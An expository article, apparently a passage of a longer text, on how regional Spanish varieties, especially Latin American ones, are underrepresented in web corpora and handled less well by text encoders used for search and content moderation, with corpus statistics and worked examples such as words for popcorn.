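# Dialect disadvantage in search and content classification: how regional varieties such as Latin American Spanish fare with text encoders

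## Spanish and its varieties, text encoders, search and filtering

Dialect disadvantage is a difference in how well language technology serves people who write in different forms of the same language. For example, a search engine may answer a question well in the wording used in Madrid but badly in the wording used in Lima, and a content filter may allow a joke in one country's slang but delete its equivalent in another's. Search engines and filters often both use a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers that other software can compare or classify. Encoders learn from very large collections of web text, in which some regional forms of a language are underrepresented relative to the number of people who write them. Spanish is a large-scale example because its speakers live in many countries, and most live far from Spain.

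### A language with many centres

Linguists call any regional or social form of a language a *variety*. "Dialect" means much the same in linguistics, and does not imply that the form is less correct, as it does to many people. The standard form that schools teach and newspapers print is also a variety, which grammars and dictionaries have codified and a community considers prestigious.

Spanish has several standards. The linguists Lebsanft, Mihatsch and Polzin-Haumann quote the principle behind the Royal Spanish Academy's modern grammar, that the norm today has a "carácter policéntrico", meaning that it has more than one centre. Concepción Company, in *Palabras de Concepcion Company*, a text on the website of the association of Spanish-language academies, adds that several regional and social norms coexist within every country. By contrast, Capdevila, Villa Turek and colleagues (2025) call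 the Academy a monolithic authority in *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries*, a strategy paper that urges companies to build regional versions of their AI products. That description may fit its history, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle behind the Academy's modern grammar.

*Peninsular Spanish* is the Spanish written in Spain. *Latin American Spanish* is a cover term for the many national and regional varieties of the Americas. Scholars have tried to group these varieties by pronunciation and grammar, but Capdevila and colleagues note that no grouping is generally accepted.

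The usual source for speaker numbers is the Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025), the yearly report of the public body through which Spain promotes the language. It covers 21 countries and territories, Puerto Rico among them. (Counts differ a little: Grandury (2024), in *The #Somos600M Project*, an account of a volunteer effort to build open Spanish language resources, gives 22 countries where Spanish is official.)

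| Native speakers, 2025 | Millions | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 47.3 | 10.3% |
| Latin America, all | 410.7 | 89.4% |
| of which Mexico | 130.0 | 28.3% |
| of which Colombia | 52.1 | 11.3% |
| of which Argentina | 46.9 | 10.2% |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| All 21 | 459.2 | 100% |

Colombia alone has more native speakers than Spain. The United States, which is not in the table, has another 45.5 million. The institute estimates these figures by taking each country's population and subtracting people who speak only another language or who speak Spanish with limited competence. It warns that the data for Cuba, Venezuela and Equatorial Guinea are the least reliable. The world totals are slightly higher in the 2026 yearbook. *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026), a report for the news agency EFE, gives more than 520 million native speakers,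 95 million people with limited competence and over 24 million learners.

### What differs on the page

Text encoders receive only the dialect differences that appear in writing, and vocabulary is the most obvious of these. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) drew on a database in which local linguists marked the words that predominate in each country. It holds 934 concepts and 9,057 words for them, with a median of eight words per concept. A car is a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in much of Latin America, while in Argentina *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* are all common. Sometimes the same word has different meanings across countries. For example, *chapa* can mean a lock or a police officer in Ecuador and a bottle cap in Peru.

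Forms of address change the grammar of whole sentences. "You come", said to friends, looks like this:

| | Most of Spain | Most of Mexico | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| to one friend | tú vienes | tú vienes | vos venís |
| to several friends | vosotros venís | ustedes vienen | ustedes vienen |

The written form *venís* is therefore plural in Madrid and singular in Buenos Aires. The Argentine pattern is an example of *voseo*, the use of the pronoun *vos* to address someone, as the academies' usage dictionary defines it (quoted in *El fenómeno del voseo*). Voseo is common in Argentina, Uruguay, Paraguay and much of Central America. Grammarians distinguish as many as five patterns of verb endings, and in parts of Ecuador people combine *vos* with the *tú* verb form. The prestige of voseo also varies by region, which is a reason to expect fewer such forms in edited prose than in conversation.

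Spanish-speaking countries share one official spelling, but people often ignore it in messages. They write *q* for *que* and *xq* for *porque*, or spell a word as they pronounce it, like the Caribbean *tamo* for *estamos*. Many also drop accents, which can remove the sign of a regional variety. For example, the Argentine *tomás* ("you take") becomes *tomas*, the form used with *tú*. The Instituto Cervantes also reports a trend in social media comments towards shorter statements and newly coined words.

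Queries also mention local names and institutions. A Peruvian with a tax question writes about SUNAT and a Mexican about the SAT, initials that Guatemala's tax authority also uses. These names are not strictly dialect, since a Spaniard who moved to Lima would also write about SUNAT. But in real queries they appear alongside regional wording, and a test that mixes the two cannot separate a model's weakness on a variety of Spanish from its poor knowledge of a country's affairs.

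How much these differences matter is debatable. Capdevila and colleagues argue that the written differences amount to significant gaps in everyday use, but they are making a case for a product strategy and do not measure the gaps. They also grant that readers everywhere understand written Spanish. According to the Instituto Cervantes, schooling and social media are bringing regional usage closer to national and international standards. Text encoders may well treat formal prose from Bogotá and Seville nearly alike, but they are less likely to do so with chat messages from the two cities.

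### What a text encoder does

To say that a car won't start, a Colombian might write *mi carro no prende* and a Spaniard would write *mi coche no arranca*. A good encoder gives the two sentences similar numbers, although they share only *mi* and *no*.

A text encoder first uses a tokenizer to cut the sentence into pieces from a fixed list, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. The model gives each piece a starting vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A series of layers then adjusts each vector according to the pieces around it, so that *prende* beside *carro* ends up with a different vector from *prende* beside *fuego* ("fire"). Finally, the model merges the vectors into one, often by averaging them, to produce the sentence's *embedding*. Some encoders instead keep one vector for each piece, which takes more storage but preserves more detail.

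Software compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the angle between them, usually with the cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and lies near 0 when they have little to do with each other.

The model learns these numbers from text. In pretraining, the software hides some of the words in a huge body of text, the model guesses them from the remaining words, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment. Words that appear in similar surroundings come to have similar vectors. For search, developers then usually fine-tune the model (train it further) on pairs of questions and passages that answer them, which moves each question's vector closer to that of its answer and further from those of unrelated passages. BETO, an encoder of this type from 2020, was the first pretrained model for Spanish, according to Grandury.

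A chatbot's model generates text one word piece at a time, so its trouble with a regional variety is often visible. A user in Bogotá notices at once when a chatbot addresses them as *vosotros*. An encoder writes no text, so its user sees only a list of results, or finds a post gone, and can't tell that a regional word caused it. Much of the discussion of AI and regional Spanish concerns chatbots. Capdevila and colleagues, for instance, argue partly that users prefer a system that sounds like them, which doesn't apply to encoders. In practice, many chat assistants use an encoder to search a collection of documents before they answer, and some platforms use a generative model to label posts.

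### One query and one post

A driver in Lima might type *cómo renovar mi brevete*, using the everyday Peruvian word for a driving licence rather than the official term, *licencia de conducir*.

In dense retrieval, the search engine cuts its documents into passages, uses an encoder to turn each passage into a vector, and stores the vectors in an index before any query arrives. The same encoder then turns the query into a vector, and the index returns the passages with the closest vectors, perhaps the nearest hundred. Many engines also use lexical retrieval, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query and needs no encoder. Lexical retrieval will find any page that contains *brevete* but miss a page that has only *licencia de conducir*. Dense retrieval can find both if the encoder places *brevete* near *licencia*. Otherwise, the query's vector may land among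 passages about renewing things in general. A slower model often reorders the retrieved passages by comparing each one with the query, but it cannot recover a page that the first stage missed.

A Peruvian clinic or shop that describes itself in local words may also never reach people who search using another country's words.

Suppose someone in Buenos Aires comments *qué hacés, boludo, te extraño* ("how are you doing, *boludo*, I miss you") on a friend's photo. *Boludo* can be an insult, but between Argentine friends it is an ordinary way to say "mate". A typical moderation system first labels the comment's language simply as Spanish. It may also check the text against a list of banned words. An encoder then turns the comment into a vector, and a small classifier, trained on posts that people had labelled harmful or harmless, converts the vector into a score between 0 and 1. The platform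 chooses the cut-offs. For example, it might automatically remove posts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator, and leave up those below 0.6.

The system can misjudge the comment at more than one of these points. The encoder may place it close to real abuse because its training data had few friendly uses of the word. Even if the encoder is fine, the labels may be wrong. If the people who labelled the training posts came from a country where *boludo* is foreign or only rude, the classifier will repeat their judgement. A filter can also make the opposite mistake. *Bolita* means "little ball" in most places, but in Argentina it is also a slur for Bolivians, and a filter trained only on the first meaning will leave the slur up.

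### Two harms and three meanings of "underrepresented"

Speakers of a disadvantaged variety may find less when they search, and moderation may remove their harmless posts or fail to protect them from abuse in local words. Scarce text does not by itself prove either harm. A rare regional word can even help lexical search, because the few pages that contain it are likely to be the right ones. The size of each harm and the direction in which a filter errs have to be measured, and the results can depend on the question format. Kawasaki tested ten chat models, not encoders, on which words people use in which country. With multiple-choice questions, Spain had the best score in nine of the ten models and Chile the worst in all ten. Equatorial Guinea came third on average with multiple-choice questions but last with yes-or-no questions. The amount of digital text from a country was generally more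 closely related to its yes-or-no scores, and the distance of its vocabulary from Spain's to its multiple-choice scores. So a model may do badly on a variety because text in it is scarce or because it is far from the variety the model knows best, and these causes call for different remedies.

The word "underrepresented" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the total volume of text. Nicaragua, with 7 million native speakers, will supply less text than Mexico even in a proportional corpus, but an encoder needs a certain number of examples of a Nicaraguan word regardless of the country's size.

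It may also refer to text per speaker. If half of a corpus came from Spain and half from Latin America, it would contain nearly nine times as much text per native speaker for Spain as for Latin America, by the Instituto Cervantes figures. Limited internet access accounts for some shortfall of this kind. The institute puts access at 75.6% of the population of Latin America and the Caribbean in 2024, up from 42.2% in 2012.

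A third meaning concerns evaluation data, the tests developers use to judge a model. If every question in a test of "Spanish" comes from one country, a good score doesn't show how well the model handles Spanish from elsewhere. In 2024 Grandury found no open leaderboard (a public ranking on shared tests) for generative models in Spanish, though ODESIA already covered fifteen tasks of the kind encoders perform, in Spanish and English. Her project's first leaderboard relied partly on English tests that software had translated and volunteers had begun to check. Such translations reflect whichever variety the software and the checkers tend to use. Kawasaki notes that La Leaderboard, a ranking from 2025, combines test sets from several varieties of Spanish.

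## How web corpora come to hold too little of some varieties

Encoders learn regional words only from text that reaches their pretraining corpus, and most of the web doesn't. Corpus builders crawl the web, label each page's language, discard pages that look low-quality and remove duplicates. They can lose regional text at each step without noticing, because the usual tools don't record which variety a page is in.

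*MarIA* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Barcelona Supercomputing Center prepared the training text for its MarIA family of Spanish models. The pipeline began with 59 terabytes of text and metadata. Cleaning left 2 terabytes, and removing duplicates left 570 gigabytes, about 1% of the starting volume, which still contained 135 billion words.

### What the crawler reaches

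A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads. The MarIA team instead used the archive of the National Library of Spain, which crawls every .es address once a year. The library also runs selective crawls of certain themes, events that matter to Spanish society, and sites at risk of disappearing. A newspaper from Lima on a .pe address could have entered only through these selective crawls. The team added no other source, not even Wikipedia, so the choice of crawl largely determined the corpus's regional make-up before any filter ran.

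Crawlers reach only public pages, so they miss private messages, where regional grammar and slang are probably most frequent. Even a crawl that covered every country evenly would therefore hold more newspaper Spanish than conversational Spanish.

### Language labels

Software then guesses the language of each page. A common choice is lid.176, which comes with the text classification tool fastText and covers 176 languages. It can mislabel close relatives of a large language. A team at Ugiat Technologies found that it labels Asturian and Aragonese, which are separate Romance languages of northern Spain, as Spanish (de la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties*). Text in these languages can therefore end up in a Spanish corpus, and anyone who searches the labels for Asturian won't find it. The team instead accepted a sentence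 as Asturian only if it contained at least two marker words, such as *ye*, *nun* or *tamién*. On a test set, this rule let in no Spanish sentences but rejected 45% of the Asturian ones.

For regional Spanish, wrongly discarding Spanish text matters more than wrongly keeping text in other languages. A language identifier may give a comment with slang, missing accents and spellings like *xq* such a low score for Spanish that the pipeline discards it. The MarIA team reduced this risk by running fastText with a low threshold and then passing the remaining sentences to a slower, more accurate identifier, but they did not report losses by variety.

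The measurements come from English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues compared how automatic filters score African American Language (AAL), the variety that many Black Americans speak, and White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. Language identifiers were among the filters that gave AAL lower scores. It is not known whether these identifiers do the same to Dominican or Chilean posts.

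### Quality filters

The quality filter is a rule or classifier that selects which of the remaining pages enter the corpus. The MarIA team, for example, discarded documents that were too short or contained too much code. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, prepared their English data with rules from C4, a corpus that Google made for its T5 model. These rules require at least five sentences per document and an average of at least ten words per sentence, so few comments or forum replies would pass.

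Other filters are classifiers that learn from examples of "good" text. OpenAI used one for GPT-3 in 2020, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They trained a simple classifier on words and short phrases to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. A high score means a text resembles the first group. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they chose because a school's address shows what kind of place its writers live in.

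Articles from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held equal, the average score rose by one percentage point for any one of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more urban population
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of local house prices
- a fourfold increase in school size

Each effect was modest, and together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored alike, and the scores of English exam essays depended far more on the question set than on the grade.

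Gururangan and colleagues measured place and class, not dialect, but two of their smaller results may matter more for regional Spanish. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those with first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower, and each doubling of length added 9 points. A Spanish filter that worked the same way would tend to remove the short, personal texts in which *vos* appears. This is a guess from English data, but it would be easy to test.

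Deas and colleagues measured a variety directly. They ran a classifier over 12 mostly English corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. (The classifier estimates how closely a text resembles the tweets of different demographic groups.)

| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 20.8 billion, sampled | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
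| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion, sampled | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 differ only in one filter, a list of banned words. By these counts, the list removed about 37% of the documents labelled AAL, but only about 8% of all documents.

The team also tested 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of AAL and White Mainstream English documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAL text. Two of the three exceptions modelled good text partly on Wikipedia, although Gururangan and colleagues had criticised Wikipedia as a narrow standard. Deas and colleagues suspect that the sources of the text matter more than the filters. Most filters scored transcripts of natural AAL conversation above tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

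These shares are uncertain. Many AAL speakers write mainstream English online, so nobody knows what a fair share of documents would be. The classifier was trained on tweets and makes mistakes on web pages, where it can mistake lists of rappers' names for AAL. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4 and found AAL features in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. The true shares are therefore probably even lower.

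The text that remains can also be a poor sample of the variety. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating AAL in their marketing. At least 12% of the documents labelled AAL in C4 shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. A Spanish corpus could have the same problem if, say, most of its Caribbean slang came from reggaeton lyrics, but the corpora with country labels don't show this.

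A more recent audit found little agreement between filters. Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a regional origin. C4's blocklist of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans. The classifier behind Dolma, another large corpus, flagged 8.1%, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%.

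The team calculated these rates, including the 99.3%, only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure the share of all such mentions that a corpus loses. The Central American group may also be small, since a region needed only 50 sentences to be included. The sentences are about Central Americans, but nothing suggests that Central Americans wrote them. Still, two annotators who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

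### Duplicates

The last step removes copies. The MarIA team's tool split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and deleted documents that shared too many of these sequences with other documents. This reduced the corpus from 2 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

Deduplication could either raise or lower the share of regional text. When newspapers in twenty Latin American countries print the same agency report, the tool keeps only one copy and its web address. This lowers the count for the other nineteen countries, although no regional wording is lost. Deduplication may even raise the share of informal text, which people rarely copy word for word. The MarIA team's figures cover only total size, so they show neither effect.

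### Guessing where a page comes from

Measuring how much text each country contributes requires knowing where each page comes from, and few pages state this. In *Elote, Choclo and Mazorca*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2024) built CEREAL, a corpus of Spanish web documents labelled by country of origin. They took the country from the web address for 13.5 million documents, and a classifier then labelled about 28 million more. A second version, from January 2025, holds almost ten times as much data.

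Web addresses don't reliably show which variety of Spanish a page is written in. Many Spanish and Latin American newspapers use .com, which belongs to no country. Companies everywhere use the Colombian ending .co, so de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues ignored it. People also publish across borders, and the team estimated that 5.2% of the documents on Spain's domains are in Latin American Spanish.

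The same team labelled the whole Spanish part of MADLAD-400, a web corpus in more than 400 languages. The Spanish part contains 250.9 million documents from 5 million websites, and 39.8 million of the documents (16%) are on Spain's domains. To label the rest, the team trained a classifier on 912,000 documents from Spain's domains and as many from Latin American ones, with at most 200 from any one website. They first deleted capitalised words so the classifier couldn't simply learn that pages about Madrid come from Spain.

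On websites it had not seen, the classifier was right about 96% of the documents it placed in Spain with a score of at least 0.9, and it found 74% of the documents on Spanish domains. Those figures only measure agreement with web addresses, so the team also counted grammatical markers. Of every 1,000 documents scoring at least 0.9, 175 contained *vosotros* forms and 5 contained voseo. Among documents scoring below 0.1, the counts were 12 and 32. So the classifier seems to follow how people write.

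The classifier is close to random on single sentences. *El banco abre a las nueve* ("the bank opens at nine") could come from anywhere, and the classifier needs a whole document for enough small preferences to add up. Only 5.6% of the team's Latin American training sentences contained an explicit regional feature because, as they put it, web news "rarely mentions peanuts or parking". Such a classifier would be of little use for detecting the variety of a short search query.

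The team averaged the scores over each .com website. They counted a site as Peninsular if it had at least 20 documents and an average score of at least 0.85, which added 241,801 websites. Under their final rule for Peninsular text, they accepted a document from these sites or from Spain's domains if it scored at least 0.9 and contained no voseo or Latin American vocabulary.

This rule selected 71.1 million documents, at least 41.8 million of them from outside Spain's domains. Counting only .es addresses would have left out more than half. To check the rule, the team read 72 of the selected documents and found none that were Latin American. If 4% of the selected documents were Latin American, a sample of 72 would contain none only about one time in twenty (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05), so the true share is probably below 4%. A corresponding rule selected 61.9 million Latin American documents, but the team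 reports no such check for them.

### Text per speaker

These counts make it possible to calculate how much text each side has for its number of speakers. Let *D* be the number of documents and *N* the number of native speakers in millions, from the Instituto Cervantes' figures for 2025. The representation ratio is

R = (D_Spain / N_Spain) / (D_LatAm / N_LatAm) = (71.1 / 47.3) / (61.9 / 410.7) ≈ 10

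The rules found about one and a half documents for every native speaker in Spain and one for every seven in Latin America. Internet access explains only part of this gap. Spain still has about 7.5 times as many documents per speaker when the calculation counts everyone in Spain but only the 75.6% of Latin Americans who are online.

The ratio of 10 is a rough estimate, because the team wanted clean training text and left out every doubtful document. Neither rule selected the other 117.9 million documents, 47% of the total, which may include a great deal of Latin American text in neutral prose. The Latin American rule also excluded voseo, since the team wanted a neutral Spanish for translation. By the marker counts above, this removes only about 3% of the documents, but they are the ones with the most distinctive regional grammar. Ignoring .co addresses probably misses some Colombian text.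 The calculation also leaves out native speakers in the United States, whose pages the classifier has to assign to one side or the other.

Other assumptions give lower ratios:

| Basis | Documents, Spain | Documents, Latin America | Ratio per native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400, selection rules | 71.1 million | 61.9 million | 10.0 |
| MADLAD-400, all unselected documents counted as Latin American | 71.1 million | 179.8 million | 3.4 |
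| CEREAL version 1, country from web address | 5.7 million | 7.7 million | 6.4 |

The second row intentionally overestimates the amount of Latin American text, since some of the unselected pages certainly come from Spain. Even so, Spain has more than three times as much text per native speaker as Latin America, if the classifier is roughly right about the 71.1 million. Latin America may still have more text in total.

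MarIA is a more lopsided case, although a commonly repeated figure makes it look balanced. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, del Pozo Huerta and colleagues (2025) write that the training data is 50% Peninsular Spanish and also includes English, citing *El Sesgo Lingüístico Digital (SLD) en la inteligencia artificial* by Muñoz-Basols and colleagues (2024).

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues' account of how they developed MarIA doesn't support the 50% figure. They drew mainly on .es sites, deleted text that was not in Spanish, and give no breakdown by variety. If those sites resemble the ones in MADLAD-400, where about 5% of documents were Latin American, then nearly all of MarIA's text comes from Spain and 50% is far too low. In *Sobre los loros que hablan español* (2022), del Rio Riande doubted that MarIA could adapt to River Plate Spanish and knew of no study of its geographic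 bias.

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues also write that most of CEREAL is Peninsular. In version 1, Spain accounts for 42% of the documents whose country was identified from the web address, 57% of those that the classifier labelled, and 52% overall. The 57% figure is less reliable because the classifier could choose only between Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Spain and a mixed class, so it could not label a page as Peruvian or Cuban.

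### Which countries are scarce

Coverage differs widely among Latin American countries. CEREAL's project page, *el Corpus del Español REAL*, lists the number of documents for each country. The table below combines these counts with the Instituto Cervantes' speaker numbers for six countries.

| Country | Documents, from web address | Per 1,000 native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5,714,316 | 121 |
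| Argentina | 1,969,559 | 42 |
| Mexico | 2,443,404 | 19 |
| Colombia | 649,991 | 12 |
| Nicaragua | 36,880 | 5 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 801 | 0.7 |

Argentina has more than twice as much text per speaker as Mexico. The Colombian figure may even be too high, if it includes text from companies elsewhere with .co addresses.

Argentina, Mexico and Chile supply 72% of the Latin American documents. The six Central American countries from Guatemala to Panama have 287,000 documents in total, fewer than Peru alone. Puerto Rico has the fewest in the region, with 11,972, although this may just be because its sites tend to use .com. MADLAD-400 seems to have a similar imbalance, since de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues limited each country domain to 15% of their Latin American sentences to stop Mexico, Argentina and Chile from dominating.

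The size of a country's economy explains much of the pattern. *Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish* (Kawasaki, 2026) compared the amount of text from each of 21 countries in CEREAL with the size of its economy and found a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical order).

A model can learn less about a country's words when it has little text from that country. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained separate word vectors on the pages from each country. The vectors from Spain cover 596,843 words and those from Nicaragua 31,346. They then used the vectors to match Spanish words with their English translations, country by country. Vectors from the matching country worked best, even better than vectors trained on the whole collection, so text from Spain doesn't fully replace text from Mexico.

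Text volume does not fully explain how well models know a country's words. Kawasaki found no significant correlation between GPT models' knowledge of a country's words and the amount of text CEREAL has from that country (0.16 for yes-or-no questions and −0.31 for multiple choice). Equatorial Guinea has the least text of the 21 countries, but the models did well on its multiple-choice questions, probably because its vocabulary is close to Spain's. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues had reported an almost perfect correlation, but from only 30 questions and seven broad regions.

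Chile again scores lowest despite having a lot of text, which is the strongest evidence against text volume as the explanation. But the reference answers may be partly responsible for its low score. For "car" in Chile they list *carro* and *coche*, so *auto*, the everyday Chilean word, is marked wrong. Kawasaki also had to use CEREAL as a stand-in for OpenAI's training data, which OpenAI does not publish.

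### A model that leans the other way

Although Spain has much more text per speaker, De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues found that the Spanish of Google's translation model trained on MADLAD-400 leans Latin American. They tested the model before fine-tuning it for each variety. In short test sentences that called for an informal plural "you", it used Spain's *vosotros* only 10% of the time. It used Spain's everyday vocabulary in 62% of the relevant sentences in one test, and Latin American vocabulary in 74% of those in another.

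This is consistent with the counts, because Latin American text may well be the larger part of the corpus in total even though it is scarce per speaker. *Ustedes* is also the formal plural in Spain, so it appears in text from both regions, while *vosotros* appears mainly in text from Spain. A model that always writes the most likely word can also turn a slight majority in its training text into a strong preference.

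Single words are weak evidence that a corpus or model leans toward one variety. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues say that *Dejé mi teléfono celular en el coche* ("I left my cell phone in the car") mixes a Latin American word for the phone with a Peninsular word for the car. But the database that Kawasaki used lists *coche* as a predominant word in Mexico too, so a Mexican could have written the whole sentence. The same doubt applies to the evidence about BERTIN, an encoder trained on Spanish web text from another multilingual corpus. Javier de la Rosa, one of its developers, told del Rio Riande that it usually favored Peninsular words, for example *coche* over *auto* and *carro*.

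## What an encoder learns about words it has rarely seen

An encoder can learn what a word means only from the training sentences that contain it. Few training sentences contain *canguil*, the Ecuadorian word for popcorn, because web corpora hold little text from Ecuador. How much a shortage of examples harms a word's vector depends on the training process, which usually has two stages for search encoders.

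### Guessing hidden words

In pretraining, the software often hides about 15% of the word pieces in each passage for the encoder to guess. For one hidden position, the layers turn the surrounding text into a vector *h*. The encoder also stores a vector *e* for every piece in the tokenizer's list. It gives each piece *w* a probability according to how well the two vectors match:

p(w) = exp(h · e_w) / Σ_v exp(h · e_v)

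The sum runs over all the pieces *v* in the list. If *c* is the piece that the software hid, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

L = −log p(c)

Giving the right piece a probability of 0.9 costs 0.1, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6.

After each guess, training adjusts the stored vectors. The right piece moves towards the context by a step proportional to (1 − p(c)) h, and every other piece moves away by a step proportional to p(w) h. So the strongest pull on a piece comes when the software hides that very piece. A piece that occurs 20 times in the corpus gets about three such pulls each time training goes through the corpus, while one that occurs two million times gets 300,000. (In many encoders the same vector also represents the piece when it is visible, so it changes a little then too.)

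After three training updates, a word's vector still depends heavily on its random starting values and on which sentences happened to contain the word. If most examples of *canguil* come from one cinema's price list, its vector will end up near the vectors for words like "ticket" and "price".

### Learning which texts match

The later fine-tuning on questions and the passages that answer them is called contrastive training. For a question with embedding *q* and a right passage with embedding *p⁺*, the loss is

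L = −log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(q, p_j)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the right passage and other passages, usually from other pairs in the same batch. The constant τ, for example 0.05, magnifies small differences between cosines.

Suppose the question *cómo hacer canguil* has a cosine of 0.5 with the right passage, which is a recipe for *palomitas*, and 0.6 with a recipe for rice. The fraction is then 0.12 and the loss is 2.1. If training raises the first cosine to 0.7 and lowers the second to 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.002.

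A few good pairs could therefore greatly improve how an encoder represents a rare word, but only if the pairs contain it. Contrastive training can also do harm, because it treats every other passage in the batch as wrong. If a batch pairs a question about *palomitas* with its recipe and also contains an Ecuadorian recipe for *canguil*, the loss pushes the question away from the Ecuadorian recipe, even though that recipe would also answer it.

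### Five words for popcorn

Capdevila and colleagues list sixteen Spanish entries for "popcorn". How often an encoder sees each one depends on how much text its country supplies. *When Elote, Choclo and Mazorca are not the Same* (España-Bonet, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) gives word counts by country for CEREAL, the corpus of web pages labelled by origin. The table uses those counts and assumes, for illustration, that each word occurs once in every ten million words in one country that uses it.

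| Word | Country | Words of text (millions) | Expected occurrences | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pochoclo* | Argentina | 986 | 99 | |
| *palomitas* | Mexico | 913 | 91 | little doves |
| *cabritas* | Chile | 548 | 55 | little goats |
| *crispetas* | Colombia | 375 | 38 | |
| *canguil* | Ecuador | 67 | 7 | |

*Palomitas* is also the usual word in Spain. Spain's part of CEREAL has roughly three billion words, so it alone would add about 300 occurrences. An encoder trained on this text would get more than fifty examples of *palomitas* for each one of *canguil*.

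Encoders have seen *cabritas* often, but mainly in sentences about goats, so the surrounding text has to override that meaning. *Canguil* has no competing meaning, but it probably isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary. A tokenizer might split it into *can*, *gu* and *il*, which occur in hundreds of unrelated words (*can* is a literary word for "dog"). The encoder then has to learn from a handful of examples that this sequence means popcorn. Splitting can also help if one of the pieces has a related meaning. For example, a tokenizer might split *pochoclo* into *po* and *choclo*, which is the word for corn in much of South America.

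When the encoder has learned little about *canguil*, the rest of the query determines the results, so a search for *máquina de canguil* may bring up coffee machines.

### A baby or a bus

*Guagua* means a bus in Cuba, Puerto Rico, the Dominican Republic and the Canary Islands, and a baby in Chile, Ecuador and Bolivia. Older models store a single fixed vector for each word, which for *guagua* is roughly a weighted average:

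v ≈ a · v_baby + (1 − a) · v_bus

where *a* is the share of examples in which the word means "baby". If people use the word equally often in all these countries, the CEREAL counts put *a* at about 0.8. Chile, Ecuador and Bolivia have 664 million words of text, against 148 million for Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico. (The counts don't separate the Canary Islands from the rest of Spain.)

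A modern encoder starts from a blend of this kind, and its layers then adjust the vector to fit the sentence. In *la guagua llora* ("the guagua is crying"), the context points to a baby, and in *perdí la guagua de las ocho* ("I missed the eight o'clock guagua"), it points to a bus. Search queries are often too short to provide such context. *Asiento para guagua* ("seat for a guagua") would mean a child seat in Santiago and a bus seat in Havana. The encoder will probably favour the meaning that was more frequent in training, and a Cuban user will see pages about babies.

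### Vectors trained country by country

España-Bonet and colleagues trained a separate set of fixed word vectors for each of 24 countries and looked at the nearest neighbours of the usual words for corn. *Choclo* in Chile and *elote* in Mexico both had food words as neighbours, but shared almost none of them. In Spain, most neighbours of *mazorca* related to a type of light bulb that is also called *mazorca* there. *Vos* was near verb forms such as *sabés* in the vectors for Argentina, but mostly near foreign words in those for Spain, because Spaniards hardly use it.

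They also compared whole sets of vectors. For their preferred measure, they took the 100 most frequent words in each country, linked each word to its nearest neighbours, and compared the shapes of the two resulting networks. Identical shapes score 0. To estimate the noise in these scores, they first compared sets trained on different samples of text from Spain, which scored about 2. They relied less on an alternative measure because it ranked countries largely by how much text each had (a rank correlation of 0.8).

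When the countries with more data were grouped by these scores, the clearest pattern was whether a country uses voseo. In the web text, the countries without voseo were grouped together, with two exceptions: Uruguay, which has voseo, was placed with them, and the Dominican Republic, which doesn't, was placed with the voseo countries. In a second set of vectors, trained on Twitter posts, Spain was grouped with the voseo countries. Neither grouping followed geography.

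The 100 most frequent words of Spanish are mostly words like *de*, *que* and *no*, so this measure picks up differences in grammar and would miss regional differences in the word for popcorn. The vectors also use older technology than modern encoders, which learn all the varieties together and share what they learn among them.

### Does the tokenizer cause the gap?

An encoder could do worse on a variety because the tokenizer splits the variety's words into too many pieces, because the training data contain too little of it, or because of training after pretraining. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tried to separate these causes for English by comparing texts with the same meaning in AAL and Standard American English. Most of the tests use generative models, and only some of the tokenizer counts and one embedding test concern encoders.

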